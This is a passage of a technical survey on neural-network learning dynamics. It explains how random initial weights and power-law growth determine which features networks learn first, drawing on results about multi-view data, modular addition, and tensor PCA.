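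Width also made flips rarer in linear networks, but for a different reason. In those networks, the strength of a direction was a sum over all neurons, and with 100 neurons its starting value varied by about 14% between seeds. The largest of 100 starting overlaps varies by about as much, but here no logarithm reduces the effect of that variation on the learning time, as it does in the linear network.

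Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Frontiers in Deep Feature Learning*, provide evidence that the neurons with the most favorable starting weights determine how soon a network learns a feature. They trained two-layer ReLU networks on a puzzle with 100 on-off switches, three of which control a lamp, so that flipping any of the three always changes the lamp. No single switch or pair is correlated with the lamp, so the data look like noise until the network has found all three. In the paper's analysis, a wide network searches from many random starts in parallel. Each neuron's starting weights affect how many examples it needs to find the three switches, and the neurons that need the fewest determine how many the network needs.

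The experiments varied width and data over several factors of ten, with 50 runs per combination. Wider networks succeeded with fewer examples, and near the boundary between failure and success, only some runs worked. Edelman and colleagues also prove that width, training steps, data and luck can partly replace one another. The experiments support the idea that the best starting neuron matters, but they do not test an order between features, because the three switches act as one joint feature.

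### Units that separate by starting size

The same arithmetic applies to units competing for a single feature. Zhang and colleagues study networks whose output is quadratic in the input weights of each unit:

f(x) = v₁·u₁ᵀZ(x)u₁ + … + v_H·u_HᵀZ(x)u_H

Each unit i has a list of input weights u_i and one output weight v_i, and Z(x) is a matrix computed from the input. With Z(x) = xxᵀ this is a network with squared activations. Linear self-attention, a simplified attention layer without the usual softmax function, also has this form. While the weights are small, they follow

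dv_i/dt = u_iᵀΣu_i  and  du_i/dt = 2v_iΣu_i

where Σ is the average of yZ(x) over the data. Proposition 5 of the paper takes independent Gaussian starting weights of standard deviation ε. When the weights of one unit reach order 1, it concludes, those of every other unit are still of order ε.

The simplest equation of this type is dv/dt = v², with the solution v(t) = 1/(1/v(0) − t). If two units start at 0.03 and 0.02, the second is only at 0.057 when the first reaches 1. If they start at 0.0003 and 0.0002, the second is only at 0.0006 when the first reaches 1, three times its starting value. This separation comes from a modest difference in starting size, whereas in a linear network it depended on the gap between two strengths in the data.

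The paper's simulations test this distinction on linear networks and on linear self-attention. The attention model had to infer a linear rule from example pairs in its input and apply it to a new case. Adding units to a linear network had little effect on its loss curve. Adding heads to the attention model shortened its plateaus, as the theory predicts, because the largest starting values are closer together with more heads. In the model dv/dt = v², the second-largest of ten Gaussian starts typically takes off about 50% later than the largest. With a thousand starts, the delay is only about 10%. Zhang and colleagues used 10 heads instead of 50 for the demonstrations in which plateaus had to be visible.

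Making the strengths in the data equal left the linear network with only its first plateau. The same change shortened the attention model's plateaus but did not remove them, because its units still had different starting sizes.

Larger starting weights usually weaken the steps in learning, but linear networks still learned in steps when their large starting weights were confined to a few directions, with a small random perturbation added. Their loss dropped quickly before reaching a plateau.

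The activation's behaviour near zero indicates whether to expect separation between directions or between units. Simulated networks with tanh, which is nearly linear near zero, first grew along one direction shared by all units. In those with z·tanh(z), which is nearly quadratic near zero, one unit grew before the others. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that higher powers separate units at least as strongly, and a simulation with a cubic activation was consistent with this. For ReLU, which is linear on each side of zero, they expect separation between directions, as in linear networks.

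### When only the choice of unit depends on the seed

A seed can decide which unit learns a feature without affecting what the network learns. Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026) prove this in *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?* for a small attention model with three heads and three input features. Each head has four weights for each feature, and when those weights are near zero, the head's contribution for that feature is roughly their product. Each weight therefore grows at a rate roughly proportional to the product of the other three, which corresponds to p = 4. The time limit in the theorem grows as ln(1/α)/α², where α is the starting scale.

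For almost every random start and small enough α, each feature ends up in a single head. Which head learns it is uniformly random, independently for each feature. The other heads' contributions to that feature never exceed a constant times α⁴. Only the sum over heads affects the output, and this sum converges to the same value from every seed.

How features are allocated to heads still matters to anyone who edits the network. The model learns two tasks, and one feature is needed for task B but should be ignored for task A. Training settles on a compromise that is wrong for both. In 4/9 of seeds, the head that holds this feature holds neither of the other two features. Removing that head nearly eliminates the error on task A and roughly quadruples the error on task B. In the remaining seeds, removing the head that holds this feature also deletes at least one other feature. Renumbering the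 heads cannot turn one case into the other, because the cases differ in which features share a head.

In Nguyen and colleagues' model, the features do not interact and each follows the p = 4 law, so two features of similar strength should arrive in different orders from different seeds. They do not study this order in the paper.

### The first unit and the first feature

From Proposition 5 one might conclude that the seed also decides which feature a quadratic network learns first. Usually it does not. Let λ_k be the eigenvalues of Σ, which play the role of signal strengths, and let u_k be the component of one unit's input weights along the k-th eigenvector. The equation for the input weights becomes du_k/dt = 2λ_k·v·u_k, with the solution

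u_k(t) = u_k(0)·exp(2λ_k ∫v dt)

All the components of a unit share the same v. As the unit grows, v grows too, so every component grows faster than exponentially. But the ratio of any two components' percentage growth rates stays fixed at λ₁/λ₂. Equivalently, when the first component has grown by a factor G, the second has grown by G^(λ₂/λ₁), a relation that appears in the derivation of Proposition 5 in the paper's appendix.

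In the earlier example, starting overlaps of 0.01 and 0.03 with features of strengths 2 and 1 let the weaker feature win. If a quadratic unit starts with those same values, 0.01 and 0.03, along eigenvectors with eigenvalues 2 and 1, the stronger feature comes first. By the time the first component has grown by a factor of 100 to reach 1, the second has grown by only √100 = 10, to 0.3. With starting values a hundred times smaller, the second component is only at 0.03 when the first reaches 1. When the starting weights are small, the data therefore determine the direction in which a unit grows, though the seed still determines which unit grows first and when.

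When two eigenvalues are equal, the unit's weights grow by the same factor along both eigenvectors, so the unit keeps its random starting direction within the plane they span. Neither eigenvector is then a distinct feature of the data, as with the canary-salmon and oak-rose directions, which are equally strong.

Another exception occurs when the eigenvalues have opposite signs, because some input patterns raise the correct output and others lower it. A unit with positive v grows along the eigenvector with the most positive eigenvalue, and a unit with negative v grows along the one with the most negative. The seed can therefore determine which of these two features the network learns first.

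The sign of v at the start does not always determine the direction, contrary to the appendix. Under the equations, v² − ½|u|² stays constant, where |u| is the length of the unit's input weight vector. If this quantity is positive, v can never reach zero, so it keeps its sign. In a unit with many input weights, the quantity is often negative, and v can then change sign early in training. If it does, the later sign determines the direction. Either way, small starting weights lead the unit to one of the two extreme eigenvalues.

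### A network in which each frequency has its own partner

Modular addition gives the opposite result with the same squared activation. The task is to add two whole numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by a fixed number n. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer networks on this task with n = 23. The features are waves of different frequencies, 11 in total for n = 23. Each neuron starts with a random mixture of all 11 in both its input and output weights, and ends with essentially one.

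For each frequency, let α and β be the sizes of the wave in a neuron's input and output weights, and let D be the angle by which the two waves are out of alignment. With a squared activation and small weights, approximately

dα/dt = 2nαβ·cos D
dβ/dt = nα²·cos D
dD/dt = −n(4β − α²/β)·sin D

These equations contain no terms from other frequencies. They also contain no strength that differs between frequencies, so the data give no frequency an advantage. A frequency grows quickly if its two waves are large and well aligned, and it shrinks at first if they are more than a quarter turn apart. When the waves are aligned and α = √2·β, the equations reduce to dβ/dt = 2nβ², the power-law race with p = 3.

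He and colleagues describe a "lottery ticket mechanism" in which each frequency's chance of dominating a neuron depends on its random starting values. They prove that if all frequencies start at the same size, the one with the smallest misalignment comes to dominate the neuron with high probability. In simulations where the starting sizes were also random, the dominant frequency typically had both a large starting size and a small misalignment.

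Modular addition differs from the model of Zhang and colleagues because of the output weights. In their model, each unit has a single output weight v, which multiplies the growth of every direction equally. In modular addition, a neuron has a list of output weights, and each frequency in its input weights grows together with the matching frequency in that list, so a frequency with a head start speeds up only its own growth.

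Width again limits how much the starting weights affect the network as a whole. With 512 neurons, each neuron settled on a single frequency, but all 11 frequencies were present after training, with about 47 neurons for each. He and colleagues used a ReLU activation for these experiments. With a squared activation, training was often unstable because a few well-aligned neurons separated from the rest, as Proposition 5 describes, growing so fast that they dominated the output and left the others too little room to grow.

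Kunin and colleagues also applied their theory to quadratic networks learning modular addition, with frequencies whose coefficients differ in size. They found that the networks learn the frequencies in order from the largest coefficient to the smallest. This fits the calculation for wide networks. When several features clearly differ in strength, the first neuron to take off nearly always learns the strongest, even though a single neuron could easily settle on a weaker one.

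### The condition for a flip

The seed can reverse the order in which two features of unequal strength are learned, however small the starting weights are, only if each feature's percentage growth rate depends on its own overlap. A factor that speeds up all features equally isn't enough, even if it grows very fast. The two cases differ in the head start that a feature of half the strength needs to reach an overlap of 1 first.

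| The percentage growth rate is the strength times | Head start needed from 0.01 | Head start needed from 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| a constant, or a factor shared by all features | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| the feature's own overlap (p = 3) | about 2 times | 2 times |
| the square of its own overlap (p = 4) | about 1.4 times | 1.4 times |

The first row covers linear networks and the directions within one unit of the quadratic model. Gaussian starting weights rarely produce a hundredfold head start, and almost never a ten-thousandfold one. A twofold head start is common in a single neuron and becomes rare only when the maximum is taken over many neurons. The rate also has to rise at least as fast as some power of the overlap. If it rose only logarithmically, the head start needed would still grow without limit as the starting weights shrank.

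The exception for eigenvalues of opposite sign follows the same rule. A feature that raises the output and one that lowers it need output weights of opposite sign, so they grow in different units, each with its own v. If their eigenvalues are 2 and −1, the feature with eigenvalue −1 is learned first when its best unit starts roughly twice as large as the other feature's best unit.

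## A proof that the order can flip: classes with two sufficient features

The rule for a flip came from a simplified model in which overlaps grow without limit and learning one feature never slows the learning of another. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that flips also occur in a complete training run, from random starting weights to perfect accuracy on the training examples. In their task, every class has two features, and either is enough to recognise the class. The trained network learns only one of the two in almost every class, and in some classes the starting weights lead it to learn the weaker one.

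### Four features and two classes

The paper introduces the idea with a thought experiment in which class 1 has the features v₁ and v₂, and class 2 has v₃ and v₄. In 80% of each class's examples, called multi-view examples, both of the class's features appear at weight 1. The other 20% are single-view examples, half with only the first of the two features and half with only the second. Every example also contains one of the other class's features at weight 0.1, much as a car's headlights can look a little like a cat's eyes.

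Gradient descent first learns one feature per class, say v₁ and v₃. These two are enough to classify all the multi-view examples and half of the single-view ones, which together make up 90% of the training set. Once the network classifies these examples correctly by a wide margin, they have almost no further effect on the weights. The remaining 10% are too few for the network to learn v₂ or v₄ from them, so it memorises the random noise in each one and reaches 100% training accuracy. Memorised noise does not help on new examples, so test accuracy stays at 90%. With another random seed, the network may learn v₂ and v₄, or v₁ and v₄, and reach the same training and test accuracy.

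These data fall between the two cases of the earlier two-neuron example, because some pictures show only the second feature, but too few for the network to learn it.

### The data model

The theorem assumes a large number of classes, k. An input consists of P = k² patches, each a vector with d entries, where d is a high power of k. Each class has two features, and the 2k feature vectors all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another.

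An example starts with a class chosen at random and contains both of that class's features. It also contains each feature of the other classes with probability s/k, where s now stands for a sparsity setting and not for a signal strength. Each of these features occupies a small, fixed number of patches. A patch occupied by the feature v is

x_p = z_p·v + weak traces of all features + random noise

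The number z_p is the size of v in the patch. The remaining patches contain only traces, each of size at most γ = k^(−1.5), and noise. Multi-view and single-view examples differ in the sizes of their features, summed over the patches each feature occupies.

| | Multi-view example | Single-view example |
|---|---|---|
| Features of the right class | both at least 1 | one at least 1, the other about ρ = k^(−0.01) |
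| Features of other classes, where present | at most 0.4 | at most Γ, which is 1 divided by a power of log k |

In a single-view example, each of the two features is equally likely to be the large one. A fraction μ of all examples are single-view, so a training set of N = k^1.2/μ examples contains about k^1.2 of them, or k^0.2 per class. With k = 1,000 classes, that is about four each.

A linear classifier can't learn this task, because the traces in k² patches can add up to γP = √k, far more than a feature of size 1. The network therefore needs an activation that shrinks small inputs to nearly zero.

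### The network

Each class has m neurons of its own, and every neuron looks at every patch. The score of class i is the sum of all the responses:

F_i(X) = sum over neurons r and patches p of σ(w_{i,r}·x_p)

The output weights stay at 1. The activation σ is a ReLU with a smoothed corner:

- σ(z) = 0 for z ≤ 0
- σ(z) = z^q / (qϱ^(q−1)) for z between 0 and ϱ
- σ(z) = z − (1 − 1/q)ϱ for z ≥ ϱ

The threshold ϱ is 1 divided by a power of log k. Below the threshold, the slope is (z/ϱ)^(q−1), so a weak trace produces almost no response. Above it, the slope is 1, as in an ordinary ReLU. The paper's main text uses q = 4, and the proof allows any q ≥ 3.

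The starting weights are independent Gaussians with variance 1/k, and m lies between a power of log k and k. Two neurons per class, one pointing along each feature, could represent the right answer, so the network has ample room for both features. Training uses the cross-entropy loss and plain gradient descent on all N examples at every step.

### The race between two features of a class

At the start, the network gives each class a probability of about 1/k on every example. The error on the right class is therefore close to 1 everywhere. Let u be the overlap between one of a class's neurons and one of that class's features. While u is positive and below the threshold, a step of gradient descent changes it approximately as follows:

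u ← u + η·S·u^(q−1)/ϱ^(q−1)

S is the feature's signal strength, which grows with the q-th power of its size and is averaged here over the multi-view examples. This is the earlier power law with p = q.

Lemma C.19 of the paper compares two overlaps, x and y, that grow in this way:

x ← x + ηC_t·x^(q−1)  and  y ← y + ηR·C_t·y^(q−1)

R is the strength of y's feature divided by that of x's. The factor C_t may change from step to step, as long as it is the same for both overlaps. If x starts a small margin above R^(1/(q−2)) times y's starting value, then by the time x reaches full size, y has grown by a factor of at most a power of log k.

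The exponent 1/(q−2) comes from the earlier take-off formula, with the running total of ηC_t in place of time.

The gap between the starting values need not be large. If x and y start at x₀ and y₀, with q = 4 and equal strengths, y has grown by a factor of 1/√(1 − (y₀/x₀)²) when x takes off. This factor is 2.4 if x started 10% ahead and 7.1 if it started 1% ahead, regardless of the scale of the starting weights.

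Allen-Zhu and Li show that at most about log⁵k neurons per class start with an overlap close to the largest one for either feature. The overlaps of all the other neurons stay near their starting size throughout training.

Most of the proof deals with effects that could disturb this comparison. It shows by induction that if all unwanted overlaps have been small so far, they remain small after the next training step. For example, the neurons of the car class never develop a large overlap with a feature of the cat class. Which feature of a class is learned first therefore hardly depends on the features of other classes.

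### The set of winning features

For one class, let Λ₁ be the largest starting overlap between any of its neurons and the first feature, with negative overlaps counted as zero. Let Λ₂ be the same for the second feature, and let S₁ and S₂ be the two strengths. The first feature belongs to the winning set M if

Λ₁ ≥ Λ₂·(S₂/S₁)^(1/(q−2))·(1 + 1/log²m)

The second belongs to M if the same condition holds with 1 and 2 exchanged. The two conditions exclude each other, so M contains at most one feature per class. For given data, M depends only on the starting weights, and anyone who knows both could write it down before the first training step. (Another passage of the paper adds a margin of 1 over a power of log k instead of multiplying by one. The overlaps themselves are only of order 1/√k, so the multiplied version must be the intended one.)

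The proof then shows that the network never learns the other feature of a class that has a winner in M. As k grows, the probability that a class has such a winner slowly approaches 1. With 100 neurons per class, the required margin is about 5% (taking natural logarithms). If the two features are equally strong, neither leads by that much in roughly 15% of classes, according to numerical integration. For those classes, the proof doesn't determine which feature the network learns, or whether it learns both.

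### From fitting to memorising

Each example pushes on the weights of its own class in proportion to 1 minus the probability that the network assigns to the right class. With 100 classes and all other scores at zero, a score of 4.6 for the right class gives a probability of 50%, and a score of 9.2 gives 99%, which reduces the push to about a hundredth of its original strength. The winning feature alone can reduce the push this much for the multi-view examples, because it appears in them at size 1 or more, while features of other classes appear at 0.4 or less.

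The winning feature starts to grow rapidly at different times in different classes, so the proof divides training into three stages for each class. The first stage ends when this happens in that class, the second ends when it has happened in every class, and the third covers the rest of training. For q = 4, the second stage ends after about k²/η steps.

In the third stage, the losing feature has too little time left to grow. Its overlaps are still about 1/√k, where the slope of the activation is about k^(−3/2) for q = 4, ignoring logarithms. The average error on the multi-view examples, summed over all remaining steps, is at most about k/η. Multiplying the slope, the summed error and the learning rate η gives a total growth of at most about 1/√k, which is no more than the overlap's initial size.

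The error stays large for longer on the single-view examples that mainly show the losing feature. The network can memorise these examples because they also contain the winning feature, at the small size ρ. A neuron that has learned the winning feature responds slightly to the patch with this faint copy, so each training step adds a little of the whole patch, including the patch's random noise, to the neuron's weights. In a space with very many dimensions, the noise in different examples is almost perpendicular, so the change raises the score of this one example and barely affects the others. These changes continue until the network classifies the example correctly.

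### Theorem 1, and why every run has the same accuracy

Theorem 1 holds for every sufficiently large k and a small enough learning rate. After a number of steps that is polynomial in k and inversely proportional to η, two statements are true, except with a probability that shrinks faster than any power of 1/k:

- The network classifies every training example correctly.
- Its error rate on new examples is between 0.49μ and 0.51μ.

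Nearly all of the error comes from single-view examples. If the large feature in a new example is the one the network lacks, the learned feature adds only about ρ to the correct class's score. Features of other classes add about Γ to the wrong classes' scores, and Γ exceeds ρ when k is large. The network therefore gets these examples wrong rather than guessing. *Towards Understanding Why Data Augmentation Improves Generalization* (2025) restates the result as an accuracy of nearly 50% on single-view data.

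The error rate hardly varies between seeds because a fair coin decides which feature each single-view example mainly shows. Whichever feature of a class the network has learned, half of that class's single-view examples mainly show the other one. Two networks trained from different seeds on 100 classes with equally strong features will learn the same feature in about 50 classes and different features in the other 50. Both have an error rate of 0.5μ, but they share only half of their errors.

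An imbalance between the two features of each class would have little effect on the average error over many classes. Suppose the first feature of every class is the large one in 70% of its single-view examples. Each class then has an error of 0.3 or 0.7 on those examples, depending on the seed. If both outcomes are equally likely, the average over 100 classes is close to 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.02. With only two classes, the average could be 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7.

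"Sufficiently large" can be a severe condition. For example, if Γ is 1/ln k and ρ is k^(−0.01), then ρ is smaller than Γ only when k exceeds about 10^281. The appendix also allows smaller values of ρ, such as k^(−0.2), which falls below Γ at about 330,000 classes. The theorem describes how these quantities scale, so its error range is not a prediction for a data set with a hundred classes.

### What a flip between unequal features means

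The even odds in the thought experiment apply only to equally strong features. The formal model also allows one feature to be consistently larger than the other in the multi-view examples, for instance if wheels always take up more of the picture than headlights. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that the order can still flip in this case, meaning that the weaker feature belongs to M with a probability of at least m^(−O(1)), or 1 divided by some fixed power of the width.

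The chance of a flip depends on the difference in size. For q = 4, if wheels are larger by a factor of a, their strength is greater by a factor of a⁴, and the best headlight overlap has to start larger than the best wheel overlap by a factor of a² for headlights to win. Numerical integration over the two largest overlaps, ignoring the small margin in the definition of M, gives the following chances that headlights win.

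| Wheels larger by | Ratio of strengths | Head start needed | 100 neurons per class | 1,000 neurons per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | none | 50% | 50% |
| 5% | 1.22 | 10% | 34% | 25% |
| 10% | 1.46 | 21% | 21% | 10% |
| 19% | 2 | 41% | 7% | 1% |

The chances in the last row are somewhat higher than those given earlier for a strength ratio of 2 and p = 4, because this activation ignores negative overlaps. The largest overlap is therefore taken over fewer neurons and varies more.

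When a class has clearly unequal features, the network learns the stronger one from most seeds. It is much more common for the network to learn the weaker feature in at least one of its classes. For example, if 100 classes all had a strength ratio of 2, a network with 100 neurons per class would learn the weaker feature in about seven of them, and which ones would depend on the seed.

Even these flips can disappear in very wide networks. By the earlier estimate for wide networks, the chance that a given class flips at q = 4 and a strength ratio R falls roughly as m^(−(R−1)). If m is as large as k, which Theorem 1 allows, and R is above 2, the expected number of flipped classes is below one. This is presumably why the paper's results on averaging several networks assume that m is only a power of log k.

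### Which premises the flip needs

The theorem shows that the starting weights help decide which feature the network learns first, and that the other feature remains unlearned. Some premises matter only for the second conclusion.

The first conclusion depends on q ≥ 3. At q = 2, growth would be exponential, and the data would almost always determine the order if the starting weights were small. The starting weights would matter even less for an ordinary ReLU with fixed output weights. Its slope is 1 for any positive input, so early in training an active neuron's overlap grows by the same amount per step whatever its size. A small initial lead therefore soon stops mattering unless the strengths are almost equal. The theorem doesn't cover the ResNets in the paper's experiments, which use ordinary ReLUs. Their depth may have a similar effect to a higher q, since a signal passes through several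 layers of weights that all change.

Allen-Zhu and Li state that the proof extends from exactly perpendicular features to nearly perpendicular ones. When two features are exactly perpendicular, a neuron's starting overlaps with them are independent. *Provably Learning Diverse Features in Multi-View Data with Midpoint Mixup* (2022), which adapts the proof to training on blends of two examples, stresses that the step separating the two features relies on this independence.

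A short calculation suggests how much the features may overlap before the race disappears. Take two equally strong features with inner product c. When a neuron grows towards one, its overlap with the other also rises:

du₁/dt = u₁^(q−1) + c·u₂^(q−1)  and  du₂/dt = u₂^(q−1) + c·u₁^(q−1)

If the two overlaps start almost equal, their ratio moves away from 1 when c is below (q−2)/q and towards 1 when c is above it. For q = 4, the boundary is c = ½, an angle of 60 degrees. The starting weights can still determine which feature the neuron learns first when c is below the boundary, but when c is above it, the neuron learns both features together. This result covers only a single neuron early in training.

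Only the second conclusion requires single-view examples to be few. The proof limits their number to about k/ρ and requires the whole training set to be larger by a power of k. In the two-neuron example with one feature per picture, all the pictures were single-view. The order still flipped, but the network later learned the second feature too.

The large number of classes is partly a convenience. Allen-Zhu and Li say the theorem can be adapted to a fixed number, such as the two in the thought experiment, by giving each class more features, of which each network then learns a subset. *Towards Understanding Why FixMatch Generalizes Better Than Supervised Learning* (2024) applies the same data model to a method for learning from partly labelled data. It also analyses two features per class, says that its approach extends to more, and reports results that support the existence of several independent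 features per class.

The restriction to two layers is harder to assess. The patches in the theorem may be the outputs of earlier layers, so the result can describe the top of a deeper network whose lower layers no longer change. Allen-Zhu and Li tested whether the data at such a level contain several sufficient features. They froze the first two of a trained ResNet's three blocks and trained new upper layers on CIFAR-100, using all or some of the channels (the feature maps that a layer produces). In a wide network with 320 channels, accuracy fell from 80.8% with all of them to 79.0% with an eighth. In a narrow network with 32 channels, it fell from 70.5% with all of them to 63.3% with a quarter.

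The wide network's channels evidently contain a lot of redundant information, as the data model assumes. But the experiment doesn't show that a race determines which sufficient features the upper layers use. When all layers train together, the upper layers' inputs also change during the race, which the theorem doesn't account for.

Computing each step from all the examples simplifies the proof and leaves the starting weights as the only source of randomness once the data are fixed. The race between features probably doesn't depend on this. Small random batches push the overlaps in the same direction on average, and over many small steps their fluctuations should matter mainly when two features are almost tied. Batch randomness matters more for interpreting the experiments. The paper's ResNets trained on random batches of 125 pictures with random crops and flips, and the paper doesn't report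 keeping these random choices the same across runs. Some of the differences among the ten ResNet-34 networks that relied on different parts of a car may therefore come from the order of the pictures and how they were cropped and flipped.

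## Many features at once: predicting the order from the starting weights

The calculations so far compared two features at a time. With many features and many neurons, a neuron that has turned towards one feature is no longer available to learn another, and a feature that one neuron has learned no longer drives the other neurons. Predicting the order therefore also requires predicting which neuron learns which feature. When growth follows the power law with p ≥ 3, a short procedure predicts both from the signal strengths and the starting weights. Researchers have proved that training follows this procedure in two models.

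### Greedy maximum selection

Each pair of feature i and neuron j has an initial overlap m_ij and a score equal to the signal strength times m_ij^(p−2). The score is inversely proportional to the take-off time in the scalar race, so the pair with the largest score takes off first. The next pair is the one with the largest score after removing every pair that includes that feature or that neuron. Repeating this until no pairs are left gives the predicted learning order.

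In this example, p = 3 and the two features have strengths λ₁ = 1.5 and λ₂ = 1. In the first model below, each neuron also has a fixed weight in the loss, again 1.5 and 1, so the score is λ_i·λ_j·m_ij.

| | Neuron 1 (weight 1.5) | Neuron 2 (weight 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 (strength 1.5) | overlap 0.01, score 0.0225 | overlap 0.02, score 0.030 |
| Feature 2 (strength 1) | overlap 0.03, score 0.045 | overlap 0.01, score 0.010 |

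The largest score is 0.045, so neuron 1 learns feature 2, the weaker one. Removing the second row and the first column leaves only the score of 0.030, so neuron 2 learns feature 1 next. If each overlap grows as dm/dt = λ_iλ_j·m², the two take-off times are 1/0.045 ≈ 22 and 1/0.030 ≈ 33. At time 22, neuron 2's overlap with feature 1 has only risen from 0.02 to 0.06.

Without the neuron weights, the two best pairs in this example would tie at 0.030. With these strengths and weights, the weaker feature comes first in about 32% of random starts where all four overlaps are positive, as calculated by numerical integration.

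Competition for neurons can also change the order. Suppose all strengths and weights are 1, and neuron 1 has an overlap of 0.030 with feature 1 and 0.024 with feature 2. Without feature 1, feature 2 would take off at time 42. But neuron 1 learns feature 1 at time 33, and if the best remaining neuron has an overlap of only 0.005 with feature 2, that feature takes off at time 200. A third feature with a best overlap of 0.015, on a neuron of its own, would take off at time 67, before feature 2, so ranking features by their best overlaps would give the wrong order.

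Such conflicts matter less in wide networks. The chance that two given features have the same best neuron is 1 divided by the number of neurons, and the second-best neuron is usually almost as good.

### Hidden vectors in noisy tensors

The procedure comes from Ben Arous, Gerbelot and Piccolo (2024), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in High Dimensions for Multi-Spiked Tensor PCA*. A tensor of order p is an array of numbers with p indices, so order 2 is a matrix and order 3 is a cube of numbers. For p = 3, each observation in their model is an N × N × N cube whose entry at position (a, b, c) is

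√N·(λ₁v₁(a)v₁(b)v₁(c) + … + λ_r v_r(a)v_r(b)v_r(c)) + noise

The task is to find r hidden vectors, v₁ to v_r, which have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. These vectors represent features, with strengths λ₁ ≥ … ≥ λ_r.

The algorithm adjusts r estimates, x₁ to x_r, which correspond to neurons. It starts them in random directions and uses each observation only once, for one small gradient step. After each step it restores the estimates to length 1 and to right angles with one another. The loss weights estimate j by λ_j, which produces the second factor in the score.

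At the start, every overlap is of order 1/√N. While the overlaps are small, they hardly affect one another, and each grows at a rate proportional to λ_iλ_j·m_ij^(p−1), so the early dynamics are those of the scalar race with r² overlaps.

The overlaps begin to interact when the first one becomes large. If x₁ coincides with v₂, its overlap with v₁ must be zero. The other estimates are perpendicular to x₁, so their overlaps with v₂ must be zero too. The growth of one overlap therefore eliminates all the others in its row and column, which Ben Arous and colleagues call *sequential elimination*. Those others begin to shrink when the leading overlap reaches about N^(−(p−2)/(2p)). For p = 3 and N = 1,000,000, that is about 0.1, and the overlaps started near 0.001. An overlap outside that row and column may decrease in the meantime, but by at most about ln(N)/N, which is far less than its own size.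 It can then grow as if the first overlap had not grown.

The main theorem for p ≥ 3 requires somewhat more than N^(p−2) observations. With that many, and for any fixed strengths, the overlaps grow to nearly 1 in the order given by greedy maximum selection, with probability approaching 1 as N grows. Although every step uses new random noise, the starting directions and the strengths alone determine the order in this limit. At finite N, the proof also requires a minimum relative gap between any two scores, so it doesn't cover near-ties.

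When p is odd, a negative overlap rises slowly towards zero and stays there. *Permutation Recovery of Spikes in Noisy High-Dimensional Tensor Estimation* (Ben Arous, Gerbelot and Piccolo, 2024), a companion paper on gradient flow, accounts for this by ending the selection when no positive scores are left. The hidden vectors still unmatched are never found. For two equally strong vectors, counting the possible sign patterns shows that the algorithm finds both in only about 35% of random starts and neither in about 6%. When p is even, an estimate with a negative overlap simply finds the hidden vector with its sign reversed.

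The prediction also assumes enough data. One of the companion paper's simulations used p = 3, N = 1,000, 1,000 observations and strengths 2, 1 and 0.1. Gradient flow recovered the first two vectors, but noise kept it from recovering the third.

### How large a gap in strength makes the seed irrelevant

If the strengths differ enough, estimate 1 aligns with the strongest vector first, then estimate 2 aligns with the second-strongest, and so on. Ben Arous and colleagues call this *exact recovery*. Any other matching is *recovery of a permutation*, in which the algorithm finds the same vectors but assigns them to different estimates. Exact recovery gives the lowest loss. For example, with strengths 1.5 and 1, the matched pairs contribute 1.5² + 1² = 3.25 to the quantity that training maximises, while the swapped pairs contribute 2 × 1.5 = 3. Training still ends in the swapped arrangement whenever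 the starting overlaps favour it.

Theorem 1.3 of the paper gives a sufficient gap. Assume that all initial overlaps are positive and choose any η > 1. If each strength is at least

(9.57·η·√(ln η))^(p−2)

times the next one, each estimate finds its own vector with a probability of at least 1 − 1/η. For p = 3, a guarantee of 50% (η = 2) requires a ratio of about 16, and one of 90% (η = 10) requires about 145. For p = 4 these ratios become roughly 250 and 21,000.

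The actual chance of exact recovery is much higher than the guaranteed one. For two vectors with p = 3 and random positive overlaps, a direct calculation from the selection rule gives exact recovery in about 71% of starts at a strength ratio of 3 and about 94% at a ratio of 16. But the chance of a permutation falls only in proportion to 1/ratio, so no fixed ratio rules it out.

In the matrix case (p = 2), growth is exponential, as in a linear network. Any fixed ratio above 1 between neighbouring strengths is then enough for exact recovery, with probability approaching 1 as N grows. Ben Arous and colleagues ran p = 2 and p = 3 with N = 500 and strengths 3, 2 and 1. The p = 2 run recovered the vectors exactly, and the p = 3 run recovered a permutation of them.

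Elimination is also less clear-cut for p = 2. With N = 1,000,000 and a strength ratio of 2, the overlaps in the winner's row and column grow from about 0.001 to about 0.03 by the time the winner is large. They start to shrink only when the winner reaches about 0.7.

When the hidden vectors have equal strengths and p = 2, rotating them among themselves leaves the signal unchanged, so the algorithm can find only the subspace they span. When the strengths are equal and p ≥ 3, the signal identifies the individual vectors, and the algorithm finds each of them in an order that depends only on the starting overlaps. The case of p = 2 with strengths that are very close but not equal remains open in the paper.

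### A two-layer network with many features

Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, proved a similar result for a neural network. The inputs are Gaussian vectors with d entries, and the correct output is

f*(x) = a₁σ(v₁·x) + a₂σ(v₂·x) + … + a_Pσ(v_P·x)

The P features v_k are again perpendicular, and a₁ ≥ a₂ ≥ … are their strengths, scaled so their squares add up to 1. The network uses the same σ, and neuron j contributes |w_j|²·σ(w_j·x/|w_j|). The direction of its weights determines which pattern it responds to, and their length sets its output weight. Training adjusts both together, with a new example at every step.

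The function σ must be even and have an *information exponent* above 2. This exponent is the lowest degree above zero with a non-zero coefficient when σ is expanded in Hermite polynomials, the standard family for Gaussian inputs. For example, the fourth Hermite polynomial, which is proportional to z⁴ − 6z² + 3, has information exponent 4. A higher exponent means that a neuron with a small overlap receives a weaker signal. The exponent has the same role as p in the scalar race.

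For exponent 4, let u be the squared overlap between a neuron's direction and a feature of strength a. Under gradient flow, and as long as u is small,

du/dt = 8a·u²,  with the solution  u(t) = 1/(1/u(0) − 8at)

so the learning time is 1/(8a·u(0)). For a general exponent 2I, Ren and colleagues give the number of training steps as

T = 1/(4I(I − 1)·c²·a·η·u(0)^(I−1))

where c is the first non-zero Hermite coefficient and η is the learning rate. Which neuron's u(0) belongs in the formula follows from greedy maximum selection. The score is a·u(0)^(I−1), with no separate weight for the neuron, since all neurons now start on equal terms.

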